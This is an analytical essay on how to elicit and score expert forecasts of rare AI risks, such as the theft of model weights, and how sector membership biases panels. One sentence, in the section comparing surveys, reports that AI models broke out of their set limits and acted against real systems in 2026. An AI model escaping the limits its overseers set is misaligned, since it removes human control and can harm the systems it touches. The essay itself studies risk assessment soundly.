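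An organiser can learn more from near-term questions by choosing ones that bear on the distant event, but the events that would change estimates most are often very unlikely. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock illustrate this trade-off with nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction, but they put its chance at below 0.001%, so asking about it would almost certainly teach nobody anything. A naval skirmish in the South China Sea that kills a few people is much more likely, at 1% to 10%, but would hardly change anyone's estimate. The best questions fall between these extremes. For the theft of model weights, an organiser might ask whether a leading AI company will confirm by 2028 that state hackers reached the systems that hold its models.

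### Forecasts old enough to check

A few long-range forecasts can already be checked against what happened. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts for the probability of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would shift. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on subjects where specialists had no advantage.

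This is the most direct evidence that expertise can help over decades, and it is encouraging for panels on weapons and spying. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, so that forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right. A country needs years and large, visible facilities to build a nuclear bomb, whereas the AI systems of 2050 may have little in common with the ones today's specialists know.

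The result also depended on which rare events had happened, as any comparison of forecasters based on such events can. The researchers found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had got the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before then.

Nobody knows how fast forecasting accuracy fades in general, so a minister who relies on a forecast for 2050 is implicitly guessing the rate. In planning a tournament on existential risks, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock assumed that a forecaster's skill after *t* years is her short-run skill multiplied by *d*^√*t*. After 25 years, she would keep 24% of that skill if *d* were 0.75 and 59% if it were 0.9. They chose both values for illustration and hoped that better methods would bring forecasters closer to 0.9.

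### Test questions and Cooke's method

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to test experts at the time of the survey and give the better ones more weight. He calls it the Classical Model. It assumes that an expert who is good at judging her uncertainty on test questions from her field is also good at judging it on the question that matters. It works like this:

1. The organiser finds ten or so test questions whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser knows or soon will.
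2. For each one, every expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.
3. The organiser counts how many true answers fall in each of the four intervals these values create. For a perfect judge of uncertainty, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that a perfect judge would do at least as badly by chance. Her *information* score is higher the narrower her ranges are.
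5. Her weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

A simpler version that counts only the answers outside an expert's 90% ranges shows how harsh this is. If two of ten answers fall outside, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 26% of the time. If seven fall outside, a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 tries. The expert with seven misses could give ranges half as wide as those of the expert with two and still have practically no weight. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

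To test whether weighting the experts helps, researchers set the weights using most of the test questions and then check the weighted panel on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied this test to 33 studies, and the weighted combination beat an equally weighted one in 26. If weighting made no difference, a result that good would occur about once in a thousand times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) updated the analysis to cover 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted combination did better in 42.

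The update also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. The researchers shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, then compared the gaps between the best and worst members in the real and shuffled panels. The gaps were larger in the real panels, by a margin that chance could hardly explain.

Earlier, smaller checks give some reason to doubt the method. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether the weights work on new questions, found that they did better in 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good 21% of the time. Cooke also co-wrote both larger analyses, though he has published the data.

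On questions that hadn't been used to set the weights, the weighted panels in the 49 studies outperformed the equally weighted ones overall because their ranges were narrower. Their statistical accuracy was slightly worse (0.43 compared with 0.54). A minister who fears being surprised by an extreme outcome may not want to give up accuracy for narrower ranges.

Much of the improvement comes from combining the experts' whole distributions, even without weights. One test question, from a survey on food poisoning, asked how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' middle values was 533, but Cooke and colleagues got close to 200 by combining the experts' distributions and taking the median of the result, with or without weights. Over all the questions, averaging the middle values typically produced errors 1.65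 times as large as those of the weighted combination and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted one. So an organiser who asks for ranges and combines them this way gets most of the benefit without testing the experts.

In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-scoring combination of the experts' judgments was identical to the single best expert's judgment. Using that combination may be statistically sound, but a government would have trouble explaining why it convened twenty people and published one person's view.

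For rare AI events, a more basic problem is that the tests measure the wrong skill. An organiser could ask security experts how many days companies took to notice intrusions last year, or how many breaches a regulator recorded. Ten such questions can show whether an expert's 90% ranges are far too narrow, but not whether she can tell 0.1% from 1%, which would take the thousands of questions calculated above. Hanea and Nane also describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Good test questions about AI go out of date quickly, too. The method is probably most useful for estimating the inputs to a risk model, such as the number of attacks per year, because these are quantities like the ones in the test.

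### Predicting what other panellists will say

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, doesn't use outcomes. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into two teams and rewards each forecaster for how close her forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can score the forecasts the next day, even on a question about 2100. The method assumes that the best way to predict the forecasts of careful people who are seeking the truth is to seek it too.

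Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether people forecast as accurately when rewarded for predicting superforecasters' forecasts as when rewarded for predicting the outcome. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, and a second for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the control group, so rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome. On a second measure, which used the forecasters' whole ranges, it worked slightly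 worse (−0.51 compared with −0.61), but still better than no incentive.

However, the superforecasters in that experiment were competing for prizes for accuracy, so people who predicted their forecasts were predicting something tied to reality. On a question about 2100, both teams would only be predicting each other, which this experiment didn't test. In a second study in the same paper, two teams of a dozen forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues think stand up well in hindsight. But teams that earn money by agreeing have a reason to converge whether or not they are right.

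Their own model shows how conformity can creep in. Suppose a forecaster cares about the truth with strength *α* and about the prize with strength *π*. She does best by answering

(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × her guess of the others' average)/(*α* + *π*).

If a panellist has no special information, her guess about the others is the same as her own estimate, and she reports it honestly. But an official who has seen secret evidence of a planned theft of model weights might believe the chance is 30% and expect the others to say 1%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she answers 15.5%. If the organiser raises the prize until it matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she answers 3.9%, and he learns less about what she believes.

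Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for their example, an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for classified intelligence.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may also put in little effort. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same death toll from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, none of them gains by being the only one to change. Adding one person who is known to always work hard removes the lazy outcomes, as long as everyone who works hard expects the others to reach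 the same answer.

On AI risk, that last condition fails. Since the XPT, people in the field know that superforecasters tend to give much lower probabilities of extinction than experts do. A superforecaster paid to predict the experts' answer would write something near 3% without believing it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock say that the logic fails if forecasters can rely on stereotypes of the other team, and warn that agreement may reflect a shared misconception. It would be more useful to ask each panellist for both her own forecast and her prediction of the panel's median. If the two are far apart, she either knows something the others don't or is badly wrong, and the organiser can ask her to explain the difference.

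### LEAP's question about rapid AI progress

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress resembles reciprocal scoring, except that the panellists will give their verdict after the fact. The average expert forecast that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030.

When the institute launched LEAP's first report in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A footnote described the answers differently again, as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. Critics on an online forum noticed that these were three different questions, and one worked out how much the answers could differ.

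Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. To predict the share of votes for "rapid", she has to estimate how many panellists would choose it in each case. Say she expects 49 of the 57 panellists to choose it if progress is rapid, and 11 if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people, which is 35% of the panel. That is her best answer if the organisers score squared errors, as they do for this question. If they scored absolute errors, her best answer would be the more likely of the two outcomes, 11 people, or 19%.

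| Question | Her best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to pick "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of panellists will pick "rapid"? (squared error) | 35% |
| What share of panellists will pick "rapid"? (absolute error) | 19% |

The error matters more when we work backwards from the published average of 23% to the probability the experts gave rapid progress. If they answered the share question correctly and shared this panellist's view of their colleagues, that probability would be only about 6%. If they instead expected the panel to be unanimous and right, it would be 23%.

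It isn't clear which question people answered. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. The institute had dropped another question, on students' use of AI, because so many people misinterpreted it.

The institute corrected the wording but defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score forecasts against. Karger also argued that a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say. He thought the mistake had little effect on the report because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence.

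The first argument is a good reason to ask the share question, but not to ask it alone. A panellist could answer 50% because they think rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and the panel will recognise it if it does, or because they think the panel will vote at random whatever happens. The critic proposed asking three questions: how likely each scenario is, how likely the panel is to pick it, and what share of panellists would agree if it came true. Only the second and third can be scored, but the minister wants an answer to the first. The third argument is right that the report's other findings survive, but the 23% was the closest thing the public got to an estimate of how soon AI might transform the world.

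### Whether tournaments miss the worst outcomes

All these tests assess probabilities. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks probabilities are the wrong thing to test. In 2022 he and two co-authors called the superforecasting research a masquerade, and Tetlock and two colleagues replied. Their exchange contains two serious arguments.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguish the chance that harm exceeds some threshold from the harm one should expect beyond it. Write *P*(*x*) for the chance that the harm is greater than *x*. The expected harm from events above a threshold *K* is then

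*K* × *P*(*K*) + the integral of *P*(*x*) from *K* upwards.

Expected deaths from disasters above a given threshold are the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of crossing the threshold multiplied by the threshold, and the second is the expected number of deaths beyond it. For wars and pandemics, where a few cases account for most of the deaths, the second term can be far larger than the first. The two can also move in opposite directions. If a 2% chance of a million deaths becomes a 1% chance of a hundred million, the probability of a disaster halves while expected deaths rise fiftyfold, so a forecaster who tracked only the probability would correctly report that it had fallen but miss the increase in expected deaths.

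The same authors add that a small error in a probability produces a large error in the estimated size of the event. In the distributions they consider, the harm that has probability *P* of being exceeded is proportional to *P*^(−1/*α*), where a lower *α* means more extreme events. They put *α* well below 1 for wars and pandemics. If *α* were 0.5, someone who estimated a probability at half its true value would be wrong about the corresponding death toll by a factor of four.

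LEAP's forecasts support the first argument. Its median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Multiplying 62% by 50 gives 31 expected deaths. But the median expert also gave at least a 1% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which implies at least 8 million expected deaths. Anyone who planned around the 50-death threshold would therefore underestimate expected deaths by a factor of more than 250,000.

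The argument is weaker when the threshold is already very high. Once a tenth of humanity has died, the toll can only get about ten times worse, unless one also counts people who would never be born. In the XPT, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe of that size a 12% chance. Counting only the threshold toll of 800 million, that is 96 million expected deaths. The 3% chance of extinction adds 3% of the other 7.2 billion people, or 216 million. The sum is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but including extinction raises expected deaths by a factor of three or a little more, not thousands.

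In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that the intelligence agencies' tournaments used questions that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of coming true, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their own methods to help less and less as events get rarer. But they argue that precautions also depend on probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some warnings are frivolous and would reserve extreme caution for risks that can spread through a whole system, but somebody has to decide which warnings are frivolous. Without some judgement of likelihood, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

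A minister who spends £300 million on protecting model weights, and nothing on the chance that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth, has judged the theft of weights to be more likely than the accelerator disaster, whether or not she writes down a number. Taleb and colleagues would look at how a harm spreads before deciding how much caution it deserves. That is useful because a stolen file that anyone can copy is more dangerous than a stolen machine. But this approach narrows the list of threats without ranking the ones that remain.

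Skill at tournaments may not help much with the ranking. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrate the value of accuracy with the trade-off between catching real threats and raising false alarms. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters would raise an alarm over 16% of the harmless ones and ordinary forecasters over 31%. To catch 99%, the figures are 90% and 96%. If these rates held for 1,000 possible threats of which ten were real, a government willing to catch only five of the ten would face about 158 false alarms with superforecasters and 307 with ordinary forecasters. A government that wanted to catch almost all of them would face about 891 or 950. On these figures, accuracy helps least the people who most want to avoid a catastrophe, though the rates are illustrative and come from questions with much higher base rates.

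Each side also gives an example of whether better probabilities change decisions. Taleb and colleagues ask what practical difference it makes to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if early warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Both examples are fair, but they differ in whether the change crosses a threshold at which someone would act. The minister's programme is worth buying above 3%, so a rise from 1% to 10% would change her decision, while a rise from 15% to 17% would not.

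The two camps disagree less about method than their tone suggests. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers agree that for the worst risks forecasters should give a distribution of outcomes instead of one probability, and that organisers should use something like the logarithmic score. A panel on AI catastrophes could give probabilities for a thousand deaths, a million, a hundred million and so on, which would supply the part of the expected harm that Taleb and colleagues say is missing. But the organiser would still need about a thousand resolved questions to tell whether a panellist's 0.1% should have been 1%.

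## How and why answers differ by sector

The minister can't yet use scores to decide whom to believe about the theft of model weights, but she can ask why people from different sectors disagree. A sector is the kind of institution a panellist works in, such as an AI company, a university, a think tank or an intelligence service.

Suppose an organiser asks four groups the draft question about weight theft and gets these invented medians: 4% from security staff at AI laboratories, 15% from intelligence officials, 10% from think-tank analysts and 5% from academics. The answers may differ because the groups know different things, because they have something to gain or lose from the answer, because people with certain beliefs chose certain jobs, or because colleagues read the same sources. Sector bias is a shift in a panel's result that comes from the mix of sectors on it, not from evidence about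 the event. A gap that comes from different knowledge isn't bias. For example, if the officials have read messages about a planned theft, their 15% may be the best estimate of the four.

### Telling the causes apart

Laboratory staff know how many employees can copy the weights and how quickly the company notices an unusual transfer. Intelligence officials know how often foreign services try to steal technology like this. If these differences in knowledge explain the gap between the groups' answers, the groups should disagree most about the steps that only one of them knows about. In the four-step chain for a theft, officials might put the chance of a serious attempt at 0.95 and academics at 0.6, while both give about the same chance that a stolen copy would run. Each group should also be more accurate on near-term questions in its own area, such as how many intrusions companies will report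 next year. The gap should shrink when the groups share their evidence, though it won't if the officials' evidence is secret.

A group's own experience can still mislead it. Laboratory staff see the intrusions they caught, and officials who investigate breaches mostly see companies whose defences failed. Both groups could describe what they saw accurately and still be wrong about the typical company.

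It is hard to guess even the direction in which experts' interests will bias their estimates. A head of security may give a low number because a high one reflects badly on her work, or a high one because she wants a bigger budget. An official will probably get more blame for a theft he failed to predict than for a false alarm, which gives him a reason to estimate high. A think tank that raises money for work on AI security has a reason to find the problem serious. An academic who relies on openly released models has a reason to play it down, because the government might respond by restricting those models.

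An organiser can test whether interests affect answers by changing the stakes while keeping the question the same. For example, a random half of the laboratory staff could answer anonymously and the rest under their own names. If the anonymous half said 6% and the named half 2%, something other than evidence would be affecting at least one group's answers.

The organiser could also ask staff about their own company and its competitors. Suppose staff at each of three companies put the chance of a theft at 2% for their own employer and 6% for each of the other two. They may be protecting their employer's reputation or may know about defences that outsiders can't see. People who left recently know nearly as much and no longer have a salary to protect, although they may still own shares. If they give their old company 6%, self-interest becomes the more likely explanation for the current staff's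 lower estimate, unless the people who leave are the ones who never trusted the company's security.

The think-tank analysts may also have held their 10% estimate before they took the job. Someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous is more likely to apply for a job studying its risks than someone who thinks it is a fad. If this explains the gap, new analysts should give much the same estimate as colleagues with ten years' experience, and academics who move to think tanks should keep the estimate they had. LEAP's organisers could test this by following panellists who change employers, though there may be few of them. This kind of self-selection makes the analysts' agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make them wrong, because some people changed careers after the evidence convinced them.

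If most analysts learned about laboratory security from the same RAND report, any mistake in it will affect all of them. An organiser would then expect to see a narrow spread of answers within the sector, the same references in one rationale after another, and a jump in the numbers soon after a prominent publication. Adding more analysts would help very little. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* people are worth about

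*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With twenty analysts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two. Shared reading pushes the answer up or down depending on what the source got wrong. Even if the source is right on average, it makes the sector look more certain than it should.

### AI experts in different jobs mostly agree

An expert's sector seems to make little difference to their answers on general questions about AI. LEAP's experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people from think tanks and other policy organisations. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff in the panel's first three waves. The differences were small and rarely statistically significant. Experts as a whole differed more from the public than these groups did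 from one another. For instance, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on a hard mathematics benchmark by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

The leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, much sooner than LEAP's median expert expects. LEAP's industry panellists did not stand out from the other experts, which suggests that working at an AI company is not enough to produce such forecasts. The leaders may know more than others in the industry. They also raise the money, so they have more to gain from a bold prediction.

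But those three waves covered AI progress, its use in science and its adoption. An AI company's reputation hardly depends on the share of work hours that AI will assist with, and officials have little secret evidence about it. On a question about the theft of model weights, laboratory staff have a reputation to protect and officials have secret evidence to draw on, so agreement in those three waves is only weak evidence that the groups would agree on such questions. LEAP has since run waves on catastrophes and on security and geopolitics. Comparing the same four expert groups' answers in those waves would be a much better test.

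A real gap can also matter even when it is too small to be statistically significant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that typical answers are 1% in one sector and 4% in another, and that answers within each sector have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An ordinary significance test would need about 45 people from each sector to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and sector would account for only about 8% of the variation in the answers on a logarithmic scale. Yet the minister's £300 million programme is worth buying at 4% and not at 1%.

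Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to compare the answers of academic economists, employees of the companies that build leading AI models, AI policy researchers at American think tanks and research institutions, superforecasters, and members of the public. The main funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which also supported LEAP.

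The median respondent in each of the five groups, including the companies' employees and the economists, expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run. Karger and colleagues conclude that the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

Respondents gave their overall forecasts, then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, along with a probability for each scenario. This let the researchers split the disagreement about the long-run economy between different expectations about how fast AI will improve and different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy. The beliefs about economic effects accounted for more of the disagreement. Under rapid progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% and expected the share of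 adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they were much less sure of these numbers than of their overall forecasts.

The same method would suit the theft of model weights. An organiser could ask each sector how likely the leading companies are to reach security level four by 2028, how likely a theft is if they do, and how likely it is if they don't. If laboratory staff and officials gave the same answers to the last two questions, any disagreement about the overall risk of theft would be about whether the companies will reach level four. Independent tests of the companies' security could then help to settle it.

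In the economic study, economists and the public did differ widely when asked what the government should do, rather than what will happen. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers affected by AI, but support for broader policies was lower, at 37% for a universal basic income and 14% for a job guarantee. The public supported both kinds of policy. These groups are not professional sectors, but the gap suggests a risk for any panel. If panellists think about which policy their answer to the theft question will justify, their values may influence the probability they give.

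Sectors can also agree and be wrong together, as the XPT's experts and superforecasters were about the pace of AI progress.

### Rankings of global risks

Sectors might disagree more about risk than about economic growth. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) compares how groups in the Forum's network see 33 global risks. It draws on responses from 1,302 people, including 495 from business, 312 from academia, 169 from civil society, 129 from international organisations and 124 from government. They rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 7 over the next two years and the next ten.

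The Forum describes "general alignment" between the groups. All saw misinformation and economic confrontation between states as key risks for the next two years. Respondents from government and business were particularly concerned about an economic downturn. Among risks for the next ten years, academics ranked armed conflict between states tenth, while government respondents ranked the concentration of strategic resources and technologies tenth, probably the item closest to the minister's worries about models and chips.

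These differences are modest, but rankings measure them poorly. A risk can enter a group's top ten because its average score rose by a few hundredths of a point. Conversely, if officials rated every risk one point higher than academics did, the two groups' rankings would be identical. And because the scores measure severity, they can't show whether officials think an event is more likely than academics do. The time horizon had a clearer effect than sector. Respondents as a whole ranked harmful outcomes of AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten.

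The Delphi study of 24 AI risks did ask for probabilities. Saeri and colleagues list the type of employer for 227 of their panellists:

| Type of employer | Panellists |
|---|---|
| University | 102 |
| Other research organisation | 54 |
| Other company | 30 |
| Other organisation | 20 |
| Government | 12 |
| Frontier AI company | 9 |

The paper gives no results by type of employer, and a comparison would reveal little about the two smallest groups. If the nine people from frontier companies differed from the 102 from universities by as much as the sectors in the invented example (1% against 4%), a significance test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time, and less often in practice because not every panellist rated every risk. The study's averages mostly reflect the views of researchers. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri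 and colleagues say it had no influence on the analysis.

### Surveys of a single community

Another way to learn what a sector thinks is to survey only people from one professional community, as three American organisations have recently done. Brandt and Segal ran a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on security threats from new technology. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) describes the Atlantic Council's latest survey of geostrategists and people who study the future professionally.

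| | CFR | IST | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 362 people from CFR's membership and partner institutes | 111 of 350 people invited through professional networks and referrals | 447 citizens of 72 countries |
| When | April to June 2026 | April to July 2026 | November and December 2025 |
| Background | 84% based in North America, 41% aged 65 or over | 87% current or former US government staff | About half American, about three-quarters over 50 |
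| Run or supported by | CFR | IST, with support from the Future of Life Institute | Atlantic Council |
| One main result | 54% expect dozens of states and other actors to be able to build leading AI by 2035 | Median 33% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | 58% expect AI that matches people at any mental task by 2036 |

Experts in the same community sometimes disagreed. CFR's respondents used a slider to show whether two or three actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035. Their answers formed two clusters, and only 10% were near the middle. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects progress to keep depending on enormous computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced AI cheap. Respondents agreed much more about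 politics. Over 80% expected the rules for AI to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with the technology.

Respondents' answers were closely related to their age. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. A gap as large as the one between the youngest and oldest of these groups would occur by chance less than once in a thousand surveys. Brandt and Segal also recorded where people worked, including 33% in the general private sector, 22% in academia or research, 12% in national government and 10% in AI laboratories or infrastructure, but they don't compare answers by sector.

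An age gap like this one can easily look like a sector gap. Suppose 70% of the officials on a panel are over 65 and 30% are in the youngest group, with the proportions reversed for company staff. If age were all that mattered and CFR's percentages applied, 41% of the officials and 52% of the company staff would expect a few actors to dominate. An organiser might attribute that gap of 11 or 12 points to secret knowledge or commercial interests, even though officials and company staff of the same age would have answered alike. Nationality may matter too. In the Atlantic Council's survey, respondents from the Global South rated China's future power more highly than others did.

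The IST survey is the most relevant of the three to the minister's problem, because many of its respondents have worked in defence, diplomacy or intelligence. Of these respondents, 72% listed misuse by adversaries among the three biggest threats that AI poses to US national security. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032. The median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so the respondents had probably not all taken their views from the same briefing.

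The survey can't show what national security professionals in general believe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment method may have attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and for 85% AI risks and opportunities were part of their job. A larger sample doesn't correct this kind of bias, because it only reduces the effect of chance. If worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation, they will be over-represented among a thousand respondents as much as among a hundred. Yet in the report's foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, write that the sample size was meant to ensure that the audience was not overly biased.

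The funder, the Future of Life Institute, also published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests that they did. A funder's interests could still affect which subjects a survey covers, and one of this project's stated aims was to learn what security professionals think about losing control of AI.

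According to the report's foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. But that majority is 61% of only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 who took part (31%). Many of the others said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable level, and they might have been more or less alarmed than those who answered.

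### Why the surveys are hard to compare

Differences between survey results don't necessarily show that one community is more worried than another. In the IST survey, 80% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2035, while 58% of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected it by 2036. But the IST survey took place about half a year later, during a period of rapid progress, and its respondents were mostly people who work on AI. The definitions also differ slightly. Any of these differences could explain the 22-point gap, even if security professionals and geostrategists have the same outlook.

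For catastrophes, the differences between the questions are much larger. IST asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents chose figures below 10%, typically between 1% and 5%, while 26% chose at least 10%. LEAP's median expert gave 1% by 2050 under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, but for a catastrophe that kills about eighty times as many people. Someone who accepted LEAP's numbers should give IST's smaller catastrophe a higher probability. So the security professionals appear no more worried than LEAP's experts, and may be less worried, even though their report reads as more alarming.

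The wording of IST's questions made a bigger difference than any gap between sectors. The same people who mostly gave a single-digit chance of catastrophe gave a median of 33% for AI operating outside human control. That phrase could be read in different ways. In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had broken out of the limits set for them and acted against real systems. A respondent who counts this as operating outside human control would say the event has already happened, while another might have in mind a permanent loss of control over powerful AI everywhere.

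The surveys are not fully independent. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, first author on the IST report, also co-wrote the Delphi study. Many of the Delphi study's co-authors served on its panel. Two of her co-authors on the IST report work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, and one of them also worked on the study of AI's economic effects. Shared staff can reuse good questions, which can make surveys easier to compare. But surveys with shared staff are also more likely to recruit from overlapping networks, so similar results from two of them may be weaker evidence than they appear.

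A fair comparison would require asking people in every sector the same question in the same month, and recording each person's age, country, employer and years of work on AI. Until someone does this for the theft of AI model weights, differences between published surveys are poor evidence that the sectors themselves differ.

### Specialists and mixed panels in medicine

Medical researchers have come closer to isolating how a panel's membership affects its answers. In a method developed by RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, panellists read descriptions of many kinds of patient and rate how appropriate a treatment would be for each, on a scale from 1 to 9. If two panels rate the same descriptions, neither the wording nor the choice of cases can explain a difference in their ratings.

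Coulter, Adams and Shekelle used this design in *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (1995). One panel consisted entirely of chiropractors, the other of members from several disciplines, and both rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. The chiropractors, who provide this treatment for a living, were more likely to rate it as appropriate. In panels on several other procedures, Kahan and colleagues (1996) also found that doctors who performed a procedure generally rated it more favourably than primary care doctors did.

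This is better evidence than the AI surveys offer that membership can change a panel's answer, but it doesn't show that the specialists were biased. Chiropractors earn money from manipulation, many presumably chose the profession because they believed in it, and they trained on similar material. But they have also seen far more patients receive the treatment than other doctors have, and may know better which ones it helps. Trials on the disputed kinds of patient could show which panel was right, whereas nobody can run a trial to settle a disagreement about the theft of model weights.

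Rating a treatment as appropriate also differs from forecasting an event because it requires judging how much benefit justifies a given risk. Two doctors who expect the same results may therefore give different ratings. As in the economic study, differences in values could explain some of the gap between the panels. Values have less room to influence an answer that is only a probability, so sector might matter less there than it did in medicine.

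An organiser could adapt the medical design to the theft of model weights by writing thirty short scenarios, each describing a company's defences, the attacker's budget and whether the attacker had recruited an employee. A panel of laboratory security staff and a mixed panel would then privately estimate the chance of theft in each scenario. If laboratory staff resemble the doctors, they should give lower estimates, because they protect the weights. The pattern across scenarios would be more informative than the overall gap. If laboratory staff gave lower estimates only for attacks that their own teams are paid to stop, general optimism about AI companies would not explain the gap well. The organiser could then focus on what the staff know about those defences and what they stand to lose by doubting them.

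## How the mix of sectors moves the result, and what can be corrected

When sectors disagree, for whatever reason, the number of people from each one affects the panel's result. The table shows the size of this effect for an invented panel on the theft of model weights. Its five industry members put the chance at 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 3%, and its five policy members put it at 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 20%. In the other two rows, the organiser has recruited twice as many people from one sector, and the newcomers give the same answers as their colleagues.

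| Panel | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten industry, five policy | 2% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Five industry, five policy | 3% | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| Five industry, ten policy | 5% | 6.6% | 4.2% |

The minister's £300 million programme is worth buying only if the chance of a theft is above 3%, so she would reject it on the first panel's median and buy it on the third's, even though nobody has changed their mind.

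Between the first row and the last, the median rises by a factor of 2.5 and the mean by a factor of 1.6. The median resists outliers, but it depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, and recruiting from one sector changes that count.

### When the median is sensitive

Write *w*ₛ for sector *s*'s share of the panel, and *F*ₛ(*x*) for the share of that sector's answers at or below *x*. The pooled median is the value *m* at which the weighted shares reach one half:

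*w*₁*F*₁(*m*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*m*) + … = 1/2.

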